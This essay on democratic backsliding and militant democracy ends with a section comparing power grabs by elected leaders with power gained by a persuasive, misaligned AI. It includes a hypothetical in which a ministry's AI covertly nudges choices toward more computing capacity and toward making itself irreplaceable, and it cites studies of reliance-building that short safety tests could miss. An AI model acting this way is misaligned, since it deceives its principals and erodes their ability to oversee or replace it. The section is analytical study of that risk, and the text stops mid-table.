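The midterms of November 2026 are the first American national elections since 2024 that V-Dem's experts can rate. Nord and colleagues called them decisive because worse ratings would lower the score further. They worried about the administration's attempts to control elections, which the constitution leaves largely to the states. The Justice Department had requested voter lists or election records from nearly every state and sued the 24 that refused. Trump had also ordered new proof-of-citizenship rules without Congress, though courts blocked many parts of the order.

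The elections can also affect the rating of Congress, because a majority from the other party usually investigates a president more. The part of the score that fell furthest could therefore recover quickly after a change of control. In Hungary, a simple majority would not have been enough to undo Orbán's cardinal laws.

V-Dem's scores for 2026 should come out in March 2027, eleven months after Orbán's defeat. They will be the first to cover either that defeat or the American midterms.

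## Venezuela, Colombia and Poland: opposition strategies that failed and succeeded

Opponents of a gradual power grab must choose how to resist long before a democracy index reclassifies their country. In the early 2000s, opponents of Venezuela's President Hugo Chávez tried to force him out. In neighbouring Colombia, opponents of President Álvaro Uribe mostly tried to stop his plans one at a time. Chávez held power until his death in 2013, while Uribe left after two terms. Drawing on archives and 88 interviews, Gamboa (2017) argues in *Opposition at the Margins* that the opposition's choices explain much of this difference.

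### Venezuela: a coup, a strike and a boycott

Venezuelans elected Chávez, a former army officer, in 1998, during an economic crisis that had discredited the traditional parties. Within a year, voters had approved his new constitution in a referendum. It strengthened the presidency but also limited presidents' terms and gave voters a new right to recall the president. At first his opponents stuck to elections and argument. According to Cleary and Öztürk's *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, the opposition became more radical after he won again in 2000 and issued a series of decrees in 2001.

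In April 2002, military officers detained Chávez. Pedro Carmona, the head of the main business federation, declared himself president and dissolved the elected National Assembly and the Supreme Court. Crowds of Chávez's supporters protested in the streets, soldiers loyal to Chávez turned against Carmona, and Chávez was back in office within about two days.

Chávez's opponents answered his lawful-looking steps with an openly illegal coup. Anyone could see that soldiers had removed an elected president and that a businessman had closed parliament. This gave Chávez's supporters a clear signal to resist, which opponents of a gradual power grab lack.

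That December they called a general strike, which shut down much of the oil industry for about two months. Chávez outlasted it, and the state oil company dismissed some 18,000 employees. He also made sure he would never again lack the army's support. In 2005 the main opposition parties boycotted the legislative election, and his allies won every seat. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, reports that V-Dem's 0-to-4 rating of judicial independence fell from 2.33 before Chávez took office to 0.13 at the end of his rule.

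### Colombia: delay in Congress and a court ruling

Colombians elected Uribe in 2002, after peace talks with guerrillas had failed. According to a Global Americans review of Gamboa's later book, both Uribe and Chávez attacked the press, called their critics enemies of the people and sought re-election by changing the constitution. Congress lifted the ban on a second term, and Uribe won again in 2006. His supporters then gathered signatures for a referendum on allowing a third term.

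In February 2010 the Constitutional Court blocked the referendum. It found, among other things, that the campaign had broken the spending limits on the petition and that Congress had broken its own rules when it passed the bill. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

Gamboa argues that even a small group of legislators can help bring about such a result by using procedure to lengthen debates. Longer debates draw public attention and make a bill more likely to be amended or to miss a deadline. Most of the leader's bills may still pass, but the delay helps keep judges and oversight agencies independent until he proposes something more dangerous. In Colombia, the court was still independent eight years after Uribe took office.

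### How an attempt to remove a leader can help him

Gamboa separates what opponents want from how they pursue it. She calls their aim *radical* if they want to end an elected president's term early, and *moderate* if they only want to stop what he is doing.

| Method | Radical aim | Moderate aim |
|---|---|---|
| Through institutions | Impeachment, recall referendum | Elections, legislation, lobbying, lawsuits |
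| Outside institutions | Coup, guerrilla war, or a strike or boycott to force him out | Protest, strike or boycott against a particular change |

In her account, opposition tends to help the leader only when it pursues a radical aim outside institutions. Early in a gradual power grab, the country is still a democracy, so people at home and abroad think a coup against an elected president is unwarranted. He then has more reason to repress his opponents, because they threaten his position, and he faces fewer consequences for doing so. He can jail them or remove them from office, leaving the rest too weak to stop his next reform. The opposition gave up its seats even more directly when it boycotted the 2005 election.

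A moderate opposition can still hold large protests. In 2015, Ecuadorians protested in large numbers against Rafael Correa's plan to abolish presidential term limits. When people at one rally chanted for Correa to go, Jaime Nebot, a right-wing mayor who led several of the protests, told them they would have to vote him out. Correa could not credibly call the protests a coup. He got the amendment through the legislature but did not run in 2017, and his chosen successor turned against him and restored the limits.

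The mechanism depends on enough people caring whether the leader looks democratic. Gamboa, in *How Oppositions Fight Back*, accepts that moderate strategies need strong support for democracy at home and abroad. She cites El Salvador under Nayib Bukele as a case where foreign apathy and a democratic façade allowed rapid backsliding.

### When opponents can't tell what a leader wants

Cleary and Öztürk extend Gamboa's argument to five countries and put more weight on uncertainty. Suppose a president uses a decree to bypass the legislature. His opponents may miss their best chance to stop him if they wrongly treat it as a one-off. But if they mistake a one-off for the start of a takeover, they waste their resources and may provoke him into attempting one.

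In December 2003, according to minutes that later leaked, Turkey's most senior generals feared that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan would dismantle the secular constitution, but they could not agree on what to do. Twenty days later they invited him to a briefing and asked what he had meant in 1996 when he compared democracy to a streetcar that you leave at your stop. His answer could hardly have settled the matter, because a sincere democrat and an aspiring autocrat would both have tried to reassure them.

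This uncertainty and the hope of winning the next election usually keep opponents cautious during a leader's first term. But he keeps most of the powers he gains, so his opponents grow weaker over time. Cleary and Öztürk expect radical attempts to remove him to become more likely after a second election defeat, when opponents face several more years of losses, so they may turn to force when they are least able to use it.

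Cleary and Öztürk, unlike Gamboa, think a radical aim can do damage even when opponents pursue it through institutions. In 2008, a year after Erdoğan's party won its second election, Turkey's chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to ban the party. The court narrowly decided against a ban and cut the party's public funding instead. But because of the case, many liberals and EU officials came to see the judges as a threat to democracy, and they supported the 2010 referendum that helped Erdoğan take control of the courts.

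In July 2016, Turkish officers linked to the Gülen movement, a religious organization once allied with Erdoğan, attempted a coup. The secular opposition parties came out against it that same night. Erdoğan still purged about 100,000 public employees, jailed opposition politicians and won a referendum on a much stronger presidency. Most of the opposition had acted as Gamboa would recommend, but one faction's coup attempt gave Erdoğan an excuse for the crackdown.

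Moderate strategies can also fail. In Bolivia, opponents of President Evo Morales won a 2016 referendum that kept the country's term limits, but the constitutional court set them aside a year later. Morales ran for a fourth term in 2019. After a disputed count and violent protests, the army suggested that he resign, and he did.

The five cases can also make radical methods look worse than they are, because opponents may turn to them only when everything else is failing. Suppose an attempt to remove a leader has a 50% chance of success. Democracy breaks down 40% of the time if the attempt succeeds and 90% of the time if it fails, so the risk of breakdown is 65%. Opponents who face a 50% risk of breakdown with moderate methods should stay moderate, while those who face an 80% risk should make the attempt. An observer would then see breakdown in 65% of the radical cases and 50% of the moderate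 ones, even though everyone had chosen the safer option.

This effect probably explains part of the pattern, but it does little to excuse the 2002 coup. Chávez was unpopular then, and his opponents could use the courts, the press and a new right of recall.

### Was Uribe simply weaker?

Uribe may have failed because he had less power than Chávez or wanted it less, but Gamboa replies that Uribe was very popular throughout his presidency, while Chávez had low support between 2001 and 2003. Gamboa adds in Gultasli's interview, *By the Time the Authoritarian Threat Becomes Evident, It’s Usually Too Late*, that scholars often call a leader weak only because he failed, which makes weakness a circular explanation for the failure.

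A president's strength also depends on the legislature and the courts. Kaufman points out that Uribe's support in the legislature peaked at about 40% of the seats and that he faced much stronger courts than Chávez did. V-Dem rated the independence of Colombia's judges at 3.56 before Uribe took office, well above Venezuela's 2.33 before Chávez. Chávez had also replaced the constitution before anyone attempted a coup. So his opponents had weaker institutions to rely on from the start, whatever strategy they later chose.

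The seat figures are weaker evidence. Chávez got 100% of the seats because his opponents boycotted the election, so their strategy created that part of his strength. Colombia's Congress approved both the change that let Uribe run in 2006 and the later referendum bill, so he could evidently get a majority when he needed one. The court stopped him from running for a third term.

Nobody can measure how determined Uribe was. He obeyed the court, but he might have done so because he respected it or because his opponents had given him no emergency to use as an excuse for defying it. The comparison supports only the conclusions that strong courts made Uribe much easier to stop and that Chávez's opponents made their own bad position worse.

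### Poland: what Law and Justice captured and what it didn't

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won 51% of the seats in the lower house in 2015, and the president, Andrzej Duda, was an ally. PiS could therefore pass ordinary laws but, unlike Viktor Orbán's majority in Hungary, could not change the constitution.

PiS started with the Constitutional Tribunal. Before the election, the outgoing majority had chosen five new judges, including two for seats that would become vacant only after the new parliament met. The Tribunal later ruled that the other three choices were valid, but Duda refused to swear in any of the five, and PiS filled all five seats with its own candidates. The outgoing majority's attempt to fill two extra seats made it easier for PiS to present the dispute as ordinary politics.

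In 2017 parliament gave itself the power to choose most members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. PiS also turned public television into a mouthpiece for the government. V-Dem's rating of judicial independence fell from 3.65 to 0.99, almost as low as in Hungary.

Several important things remained outside the party's control:

- Private broadcasters, including one of the largest television networks, kept criticising the government.
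- Opposition parties agreed not to compete with one another in most Senate districts, and in 2019 they and their independent allies won a narrow majority there.
- In 2018 PiS lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges, but the EU's top court ordered Poland to suspend the change, and the judges returned to work. In Hungary, the same court had ruled only after the government had filled many of the posts.
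- Poland kept proportional representation for the lower house. In 2015 PiS had won a majority of seats with less than 38% of the vote because several smaller lists fell below the threshold for entering parliament, and it could not count on that happening again.

In October 2020, the captured Tribunal banned abortion in cases of severe fetal abnormality, and hundreds of thousands of people protested. As with Hungary's internet tax, they could see how the ruling would affect them. That had been much harder to see years earlier, when the appointments that made the ruling possible took place.

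In Poland's October 2023 election, on a record turnout of about 74%, PiS came first with 35% of the vote but won only 194 of the 460 seats. Three opposition lists together won 248, and Donald Tusk became prime minister. The opposition parties could run on separate lists, whereas Hungary's electoral law almost forced Orbán's opponents to merge into one.

Tusk has found it much harder to repair the courts than PiS found it to capture them. The president can veto laws, and Tusk's coalition does not have the three-fifths majority it would need to override him. President Duda could also send bills to the Tribunal that PiS had filled. In 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, won the election to succeed Duda by 51% to 49%. Kaufman describes how PiS appointees on the Tribunal and the judicial council blocked attempts to restore civil liberties and enforce the rulings of EU courts.

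The more than 2,000 judges appointed through the council that PiS controlled are a further problem. If the government dismissed them all, it would do what it had accused PiS of doing, and people who had won or lost cases before them would not know whether the judgments still stood. If it keeps them, litigants can go on challenging their rulings. In December 2023, Tusk's government replaced the managers of public television without a new law, and even some of its supporters doubted that this was legal. In Hungary, Péter Magyar's two-thirds majority has let him avoid this difficulty by amending the constitution, but at the risk of making his own party too powerful.

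### How often democracies recover

Democracy survived fewer than a quarter of the backsliding episodes between 1900 and 2019, according to a 2021 study by Boese and colleagues based on V-Dem's data (cited in Williamson, Akor and Edgell, *Democracy in Trouble*). This can be consistent with Laebens's finding that only six of 22 elected leaders achieved a lasting takeover, because Laebens studied a later period and counted whether the leader kept power rather than whether democracy survived. A country can fall below V-Dem's threshold for democracy and still vote its leader out, as Hungary did in 2026.

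Removing the leader doesn't usually repair the damage he did to democracy. Kaufman compares countries' scores on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index before the backsliding began, in the year the leader left, and in 2024. Of the 12 countries he lists, only four had regained their pre-backsliding score, and three of those started below 0.5. The table shows these four and the three with the highest starting scores.

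| Country | Before | Year the leader left | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Moldova | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Ecuador | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Dominican Republic | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Poland | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| South Korea | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| United States | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Poland had regained nearly half of its loss after one year, so 2024 may be too early to judge its recovery. But recoveries also fail, as in Moldova, where the score reached 0.56 in 2011, fell to 0.39 by 2018 and then rose again. The United States' score never returned to 0.85 under Joe Biden and fell to 0.57 in 2025. Kaufman attributes part of the problem to polarisation, which kept the defeated party strong in Poland, South Korea and the United States.

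Williamson and colleagues matched five democracies that survived an elected leader's attacks with similar ones that broke down. They paired South Korea with Hungary, for instance, because the two had nearly equal scores on V-Dem's electoral index, 0.84 and 0.86, when their leaders began to undermine democracy around 2008 and 2010. In all five survivors, the leaders made serious mistakes. Corruption or economic mismanagement brought people onto the streets, and the leaders overestimated their support and underestimated the courts and legislatures. Where democracy broke down, leaders mostly avoided such crises or blamed them on an enemy.

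If that is right, opponents may succeed largely through luck. But a mistake is easiest to recognise after a leader has lost his job over it, so this explanation risks the circularity Gamboa criticises. It also fits her argument fairly well, because a scandal is most useful to opponents who still hold seats and can still turn to judges and newspapers when it breaks. *Democracy in Trouble* covers only nine cases, and Williamson and colleagues call their conclusions tentative.

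Courts can't provide this protection alone. O'Donohue (2026), in *How Courts Survive Democratic Backsliding*, examines 25 cases and finds that judicial independence survived only where legislators, protesters or international institutions were ready to defend it. It was most resilient where opposition parties still had power in the legislature. In Brazil, Israel and Poland, protests often encouraged judges to resist, and their rulings then encouraged more protest. It is hard to tell how far this support protects courts, since people may also rally to the courts that look most likely to win. O'Donohue also warns in an interview (ECPS, *Dr. O’Donohue*, 2026) that courts can enable backsliding, as Honduran judges did when they set aside the ban on re-election.

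In Kaufman's figures, democratic erosion is also associated with control of the legislature. Of 22 governments that eroded democracy, 20 held a legislative majority at some point. In 13 other countries, voters elected leaders with doubtful democratic commitments but little erosion followed, and in ten of them the governing party never won a majority. The evidence is better for keeping such a leader from getting a majority than for relying on a legislature he already controls. Williamson and colleagues cite studies suggesting that legislatures can do little once backsliding has begun, unless something like a major scandal occurs.

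### Acting early and acting late

Early on, therefore, defenders of democracy have courts, seats in the legislature and broadcasters to work with, but strong resistance looks excessive because the leader has done little that is clearly wrong. Later, more people recognise the danger, but the leader may control the means of stopping him. Kaufman finds the same trade-off even before an illiberal politician takes office. Other parties have the most potential allies against him while he is weak, but at that stage they see little reason to work together.

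False alarms are dangerous. When Gustavo Petro became president of Colombia in 2022, many people feared he would be a second Chávez and refuse to leave office. Gamboa says that Congress and the courts checked him when they needed to, and that he was preparing to step down when his term ended in 2026, although he would not recognise the election result. If opponents had tried to overthrow him in 2022, they would have damaged Colombia's democracy to prevent something that didn't happen.

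Moderate methods ease the dilemma because opponents lose less by using them if their suspicion is wrong. In the earlier example, a leader takes ten steps, each of which sets his opponents back 3 units. Resisting at the start set them back 5 units and had a 30% chance of success, so it was worthwhile only if they were more than 51% sure that he would take every step. Suppose a lawsuit sets them back only 1 unit but has just a 10% chance of stopping him. On average, it saves them 0.1 × (3 + 27*p*) units, where *p* is the chance that the other nine steps will follow. That is more than 1 once *p* is above about 26%, so they can sensibly go to court while they are still unsure of his intentions, even though the lawsuit will probably fail.

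This works only while there are independent judges to hear the case. Critics often tell Gamboa that institutions could not have stopped Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, in 2015, and she agrees. Her theory covers leaders who won power democratically, and she doesn't think Maduro did. In 2024 the opposition showed it could win a presidential vote even under his rule, but he began another term the following January. In the University of Notre Dame's *Lessons from Venezuela’s democratic collapse*, Gamboa concludes that winning an election does not guarantee a transition in such a regime, and that the opposition would probably be more powerful if it combined institutional and non-institutional methods.

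## Germany's Basic Law and Romania's annulled election: defences set in advance

Opponents of Chávez and Erdoğan had to choose how to resist while still arguing about what the leader wanted. A constitution can settle part of that argument in advance by stating what is forbidden, who judges violations, and what the consequences are. *Militant democracy* means legal powers that let a democracy restrict actors who would use its freedoms to abolish it. Germany has had such powers since 1949. Romania's Constitutional Court went further in December 2024 and annulled a presidential election over covert online campaigning.

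### Loewenstein's argument

Karl Loewenstein, a legal scholar who left Germany after Hitler took power, made the classic case for such powers in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937). He argued that fascism was less an ideology than a technique for gaining power, and that it worked especially well in democracies. Fascists had learned that coups tend to fail, so they sought power through "studious legality". They registered as parties, won seats, and used free speech and free assembly to discredit the system that granted those freedoms.

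The second part of *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* says that ordinary criminal law was enough against open rebellion, which a determined government with a loyal army could always put down, but that democracies needed new laws for everything short of rebellion. Loewenstein sorted the measures they had adopted into 14 kinds, including bans on subversive parties, private militias and political uniforms.

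Loewenstein's evidence that these laws worked was that fascism had not got out of control in any democracy that adopted them. But he also described the fascist movements in Sweden, Norway and Denmark as negligible, so those countries might have been safe without the laws. Czechoslovakia had the most elaborate defences in Europe, yet its banned Nazi party reappeared under another name and won 44 seats in 1935, one fewer than the leading government party. Loewenstein thought that even the best statute was worthless unless officials were determined to enforce it, and that the movements were much harder to stop in countries that delayed.

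### What the Basic Law fixes in advance

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, contains four defences of this kind. Legislationline provides an English text, *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949).

- *Unamendable principles.* Article 79 puts human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the federal system beyond the reach of any majority. Parliament could not lawfully repeat the Enabling Act today, even with every vote.
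- *Party bans.* Article 21 lets the Federal Constitutional Court ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the democratic order.
- *Forfeiture of rights.* Under article 18, the same court can take away rights such as free speech from a person who abuses them to fight that order. It has never done so.
- *The right to resist.* Article 20 lets all Germans resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available.

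The first and last of these defend much better against a sudden seizure of power than a gradual one. None of Orbán's early steps, such as adding four judges to a court, abolished democracy by itself. When a leader moves slowly, opponents can nearly always file another lawsuit or wait for another election, so it is hard to say when the right to resist begins.

An ordinary procedural rule can block a small step towards taking power. Until December 2024, a simple majority in Germany's parliament could have changed the number of Constitutional Court judges or the length of their terms. Parliament then wrote both into the Basic Law, so changing either now takes a two-thirds majority. The same rule would not have stopped Fidesz in Hungary, which had two thirds of the seats, but it would have stopped Poland's Law and Justice party from making such changes by ordinary law.

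### The test for banning a party

Only the federal government or one of the two chambers of parliament can apply to ban a party. The court has banned two parties, a Nazi successor party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. A 2001 application to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a small neo-Nazi party, failed, mainly because the intelligence service had informants among the party's leaders (Theil 2017, *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*).

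The state withdrew its informants and tried again. The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) sets out what an applicant must show:

1. The party's aims, or its supporters' behaviour, are directed against human dignity, democracy or the rule of law.
2. The party works towards those aims actively and systematically. Holding the views is not enough.
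3. There are "specific and weighty indications" that it could possibly succeed. The court calls this *potentiality*. It does not require a concrete danger.

The NPD met the first two conditions but not the third. It had fewer than 6,000 members and one seat in the European Parliament, and the other parties in the federal and state parliaments would not work with it. In 1956 the court had held that it could ban even a party with no prospect of success. In 2017 it unanimously abandoned that rule and left the NPD legal, finding it hostile to the constitution but too weak to ban.

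### The dispute over the AfD

Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, is not too weak. In September 2026 it won 43.8% of the vote in the state of Saxony-Anhalt, up from 20.8% in 2021, according to Yeni Şafak's *AfD wins Saxony-Anhalt poll with record 43.8% but lacks majority*. That gave it 39 of the 83 seats. The state parliament was due to vote on 8 December on whether to make the AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, the party's first state premier.

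The dispute is therefore about the party's aims. In May 2025 the domestic intelligence service classified the whole party as "confirmed right-wing extremist". In February 2026 a Cologne court suspended that label. The judges were sufficiently certain that some people in the AfD were working against the democratic order, but not that those people shaped the party as a whole (finanzen.at's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln* (2026)). The full hearing starts on 10 March 2027, and the losing side can appeal.

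The Society for Civil Rights, a German legal group, reached the opposite conclusion in June 2026. In a report described in news.at's *Gutachten*, it argues that no faction in the AfD still publicly opposes the radicals, and that the party often expels members, but not those who stand out for anti-constitutional positions.

Many Social Democrats, Greens and Left politicians want to prepare an application to ban the AfD, but most Christian Democrats don't, at least before the Cologne court rules. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt says politicians should want to defeat the AfD by governing well, not by banning it (finanzen.at, *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum*, 2026). The federal and state interior ministers met in Hamburg in early December and agreed on no further steps (Knauth, *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss*, 2026).

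### Why a ban is hard to time

The potentiality requirement rules out banning a party early. A later ban is legally possible, but banning a party that more than four in ten voters chose could cause the kind of crisis the ban is meant to prevent.

Suppose, using invented thresholds, that a court would think a party could succeed once it had 15% of the vote, and that a ban would be too explosive above 35%. The AfD's share in Saxony-Anhalt grew by about 4.4 points a year between the last two elections. At that rate, a party would take about four and a half years to get from 15% to 35%. The second NPD case took just over three years from application to judgment, after about a year of preparation. The party's opponents would therefore have to start work within about six months of its passing 15%, when most people would still think a ban excessive. Other thresholds would change these figures, but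 a slow procedure will use up most of any such period.

A party's aims can also become harder to judge as it grows. The NPD was fairly open about what it wanted and stayed tiny. A party that hopes to govern has good reason to speak more carefully, whether or not its aims have changed.

In August 2026 defence minister Boris Pistorius and Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, called for a smaller ban, covering the AfD in only four states. Analysts expected even this to take at least two years, according to Kommersant's *Конституционный суд Германии попросили запретить часть партии «АдГ»* (2026).

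Officials have also taken quieter precautions. The interior ministers dropped their unanimity rule, so decisions now need only 13 of the 16 states and a single AfD minister could not block them. The Bundestag also voted to let the intelligence services limit cooperation with a state if it endangers overriding security interests. These changes were quick and do not take away anyone's vote. But Dobrindt said he was thinking of a possible left-wing minister from Berlin as well as the AfD, which shows that a precaution against one party can easily be used against another.

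### Romania: covert persuasion as the violation

Călin Georgescu, an independent far-right candidate for president of Romania, had about 1% support in a poll three weeks before the election. On 24 November 2024 he came first with 22.9%. On 4 December the president's office released intelligence files that described a coordinated online campaign for him.

*A reuşit "Regele TikTokului" din România să influenţeze alegerile prezidenţiale din 2024*, Observator News' summary of a Bloomberg investigation, gives much of the public evidence. Tens of thousands of fake TikTok accounts made Georgescu look popular. According to a French government report, people viewed a hashtag of his name 73.2 million times in seven days, in a country with about 9 million TikTok users. Georgescu declared no campaign spending, but prosecutors say that Bogdan Peșchir, a cryptocurrency trader, spent nearly a million dollars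 on TikTok in support of the campaign. Peșchir says he enjoyed giving money to people on the platform and happened to like Georgescu.

On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole election, although it had confirmed the first-round result four days earlier. It cited undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technology and artificial intelligence. Officials barred Georgescu from the repeat election in May 2025. George Simion, a nationalist who had supported him, won about 41% in the first round but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan.

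Romania's annulment is probably the closest precedent in a democracy for treating covert persuasion as a violation in itself. Septimius Pârvu of Expert Forum, a Romanian think tank that monitored the campaign, says there was no fraud on election day that could explain Georgescu's result (Swissinfo's *What Romania’s election turmoil reveals about TikTok’s political influence*). The judges objected to the methods used to persuade voters. They had to decide whether voters could tell who was paying for Georgescu's message and whether its apparent popularity was real, but not whether the message was true or acceptable.

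Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign won. Pârvu thinks many people were mainly voting against the governing parties. Still, the third-placed candidate got about 19%, so the campaign would have put Georgescu in the run-off even if it won him only about a sixth of his votes.

### Criticism and later findings

Former judges of Romania's Constitutional Court were among the annulment's sharpest critics. Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, said such decisions need clear and irrefutable proof, not speculation (Nezavisen Vesnik's *Романскиот суд ги откажа претседателските избори*). Pârvu, whose group had filed complaints about the campaign, called the annulment a "nuclear decision" that might damage Romanian democracy for a long time. In January 2025 the Venice Commission advised that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, and not on classified intelligence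 alone.

The claim that Russia was behind the campaign has become harder to assess. In February 2026 an interim report from the US House Judiciary Committee, whose Republican majority disputes the annulment, cited internal TikTok documents. According to 24 Chasa's *Джордже Симион поиска предсрочни парламентарни избори в Румъния*, TikTok had told the European Commission that it had neither found nor received evidence of Russian interference. TikTok had reason to play down abuse of its platform, but the Romanian state has not published conclusive proof of Russian involvement.

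Late in 2026 President Dan said that Russian influence was not the legal basis for the annulment. Fakti's *Romania’s presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence* lists the three grounds he gave: opaque funding, unlabelled political advertising and manipulation of social media. He also cited a TikTok report of 27,000 coordinated accounts, and maintained that Russia interferes in Romania. The annulment could therefore be legally sound even if nobody proves Russia's role. But many Romanians had understood Russia to be the reason, and Dan still had not published his promised report on it.

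Other courts have not resolved the dispute. The European Court of Human Rights declared Georgescu's complaint inadmissible, which doesn't mean it approved of the annulment. In March 2026, in a separate criminal case against him, a Bucharest appeals court ruled that prosecutors had obtained much of their evidence illegally, according to *Romania, si sgretolano le accuse dietro l’annullamento delle elezioni*, an article sympathetic to Georgescu in the right-wing Italian newspaper La Verità.

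Romania already had strict rules that bar third parties from campaigning and require all money to go through the candidate. Pârvu says the authorities had very little capacity to enforce them. An official who compared Georgescu's declared spending of zero with the content promoting him on TikTok could have demanded an explanation before anyone voted. Once he had won the first round, the court could either accept a result it thought unfair or cancel millions of votes. It had no public standard for how much covert campaigning was too much.

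### Which devices catch small steps

| Device | Small steps it catches | How people can evade or misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Unamendable principles | Very few, unless judges weigh the steps together | Captured judges can set the clause aside |
| Fixed details, such as the number of judges | The listed change, immediately | A large enough majority can amend them, and a minority can block later repairs |
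| Party bans | Few, since the test concerns a party's aims | A ruling party with a friendly court can ban its rivals |
| The right to resist | Very few, since other remedies usually remain | Coup plotters can claim to be using it |
| Campaign disclosure rules | Each hidden payment or unlabelled advertisement | Officials can enforce them only against opponents |

Such defences can be captured. Honduran judges set aside a ban on re-election that the constitution had declared unamendable. Loewenstein's survey notes that Austria, which he counted among the one-party authoritarian states, banned both Nazis and Communists in 1933. Ginsburg and Huq (2018), in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, also warn that the older techniques may not work against slow erosion.

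There is little evidence that any of these devices works. West Germany stayed democratic after 1949, but it also became rich and had allied troops on its soil. The best example of a device working may be the Colombian ruling against a third term for Álvaro Uribe. The judges cited a spending limit and procedural rules that were narrow and easy to check, though these would have achieved little in a court that the government controlled.

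### Are these measures undemocratic?

Loewenstein answered this objection by comparing Europe's democracies to countries under siege. He accepted "the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles" and hoped for a "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy. e-flux's *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US* summarises an essay by the historian Udi Greenberg, who finds that this thinking was influential in the US government during the Second World War, when it detained Japanese Americans and thousands of Latin Americans. Croce (2024) argues in *Democracy constrained or militant* that militant democracy is a form of conservatism that can harm the democracy it is meant to protect.

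A better argument for such rules starts from Scheppele's point about Orbán, that no majority may make itself irreplaceable. A rule that only protects voters' ability to change their minds restricts them little. Term limits, fixed court sizes and disclosure rules are fairly easy to justify on this basis, because they apply to every party and leave voters free to choose almost any policy.

It justifies a party ban less well. If the court banned the AfD, more than four in ten voters in Saxony-Anhalt would lose the party they had chosen because of what judges thought it might do later. A ban could still be right if the evidence about the party's aims were strong enough, but that evidence would have to be public and persuade at least some people who dislike the other parties. Otherwise, the AfD's voters would have reason to conclude that the ban was itself the power grab.

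## An AI that persuades compared with an elected leader who erodes checks

In a *persuasion-led power gain*, a misaligned AI gains influence or authority by convincing people to grant it. Unlike banning a party, withdrawing authority from an AI system would not take a choice away from voters, but someone would first have to see a reason to do it.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose an energy ministry starts using an AI system to forecast electricity demand. The forecasts are better than the old ones, so officials begin to ask it about other things. In the second year it drafts most of the ministry's tenders. In the third year the minister lets it approve small contracts, because human approval has become the slowest step. Officials who have done well with its help argue for using it at the energy regulator too. The ministry's auditors are short of staff, so they use the same system to summarise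 records.

Suppose the system also pursues a goal nobody gave it, such as securing as much computing capacity as possible. Nearly all its advice is honest and good, but when two options are about equally good, it recommends the one that leads to more data centres or makes the system harder to replace. Anyone who reviewed a single recommendation would find it defensible. After five years the minister can still overrule the system, but few people in the ministry could do the work without it.

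In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that an AI might gain someone's trust before manipulating them, and that the manipulation could be as slight as a nudge toward one of two options.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how reliance on an AI that only gives advice could grow. Let *ε* be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each exchange it becomes

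(1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

where *η* is how strongly the message encourages reliance and *δ* is how fast reliance fades by itself. If *η* is 0.05 and *δ* is 0.02, someone who starts at zero follows the advice 5% of the time after one exchange, 37% after ten and 55% after twenty, and the share levels off at about 71%.

In this model, a message can build reliance even when it recommends exactly what the person would have done anyway, so a check on how far each message changes someone's behaviour would miss that reliance. In one of Oberman's examples, an AI earns a reward for approval in each round. It does best by simply answering when sessions last fifteen rounds, but by cultivating reliance when they last sixteen. A safety test that used short sessions could miss this. The model is purely theoretical and leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own.

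### Gradual disempowerment and human power grabs

The same ministry could lose its influence even if the AI had no hidden goal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need weakens if AI systems do most of the work. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Companies that insist on strict human oversight may lose business to rivals that don't, so people have a reason to accept less oversight even when they see the danger.

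An outsider might struggle to tell this *gradual disempowerment* from an AI gaining power by persuasion, but the remedies differ. In the persuasion case, replacing the misaligned AI with one that does what its users want would solve much of the ministry's problem. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because the pressure comes from competition.

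People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a ministry whose staff no longer understand the electricity grid has lost some control, even if its AI breaks down the next day. Officials' dependence on an AI therefore does not show that the AI has gained power.

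A third possibility is that people use AI to seize power for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes two dangers from advanced systems that companies use only internally: a scheming AI that covertly pursues its own goals, and an undetected build-up of power that could disrupt democratic institutions. In the second case, the AI might do exactly what its operators want, and the comparison with Orbán would be fairly direct because a person would be seeking power. The two dangers can also combine. Bengio and colleagues imagine an AI that persuades a dictator to help it in exchange for technological or political advantages.

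### How persuasive AI systems are

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against people with a proven talent for persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

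Compared with the control group, the AI systems moved people about 13 points towards the position the systems argued for, which was more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
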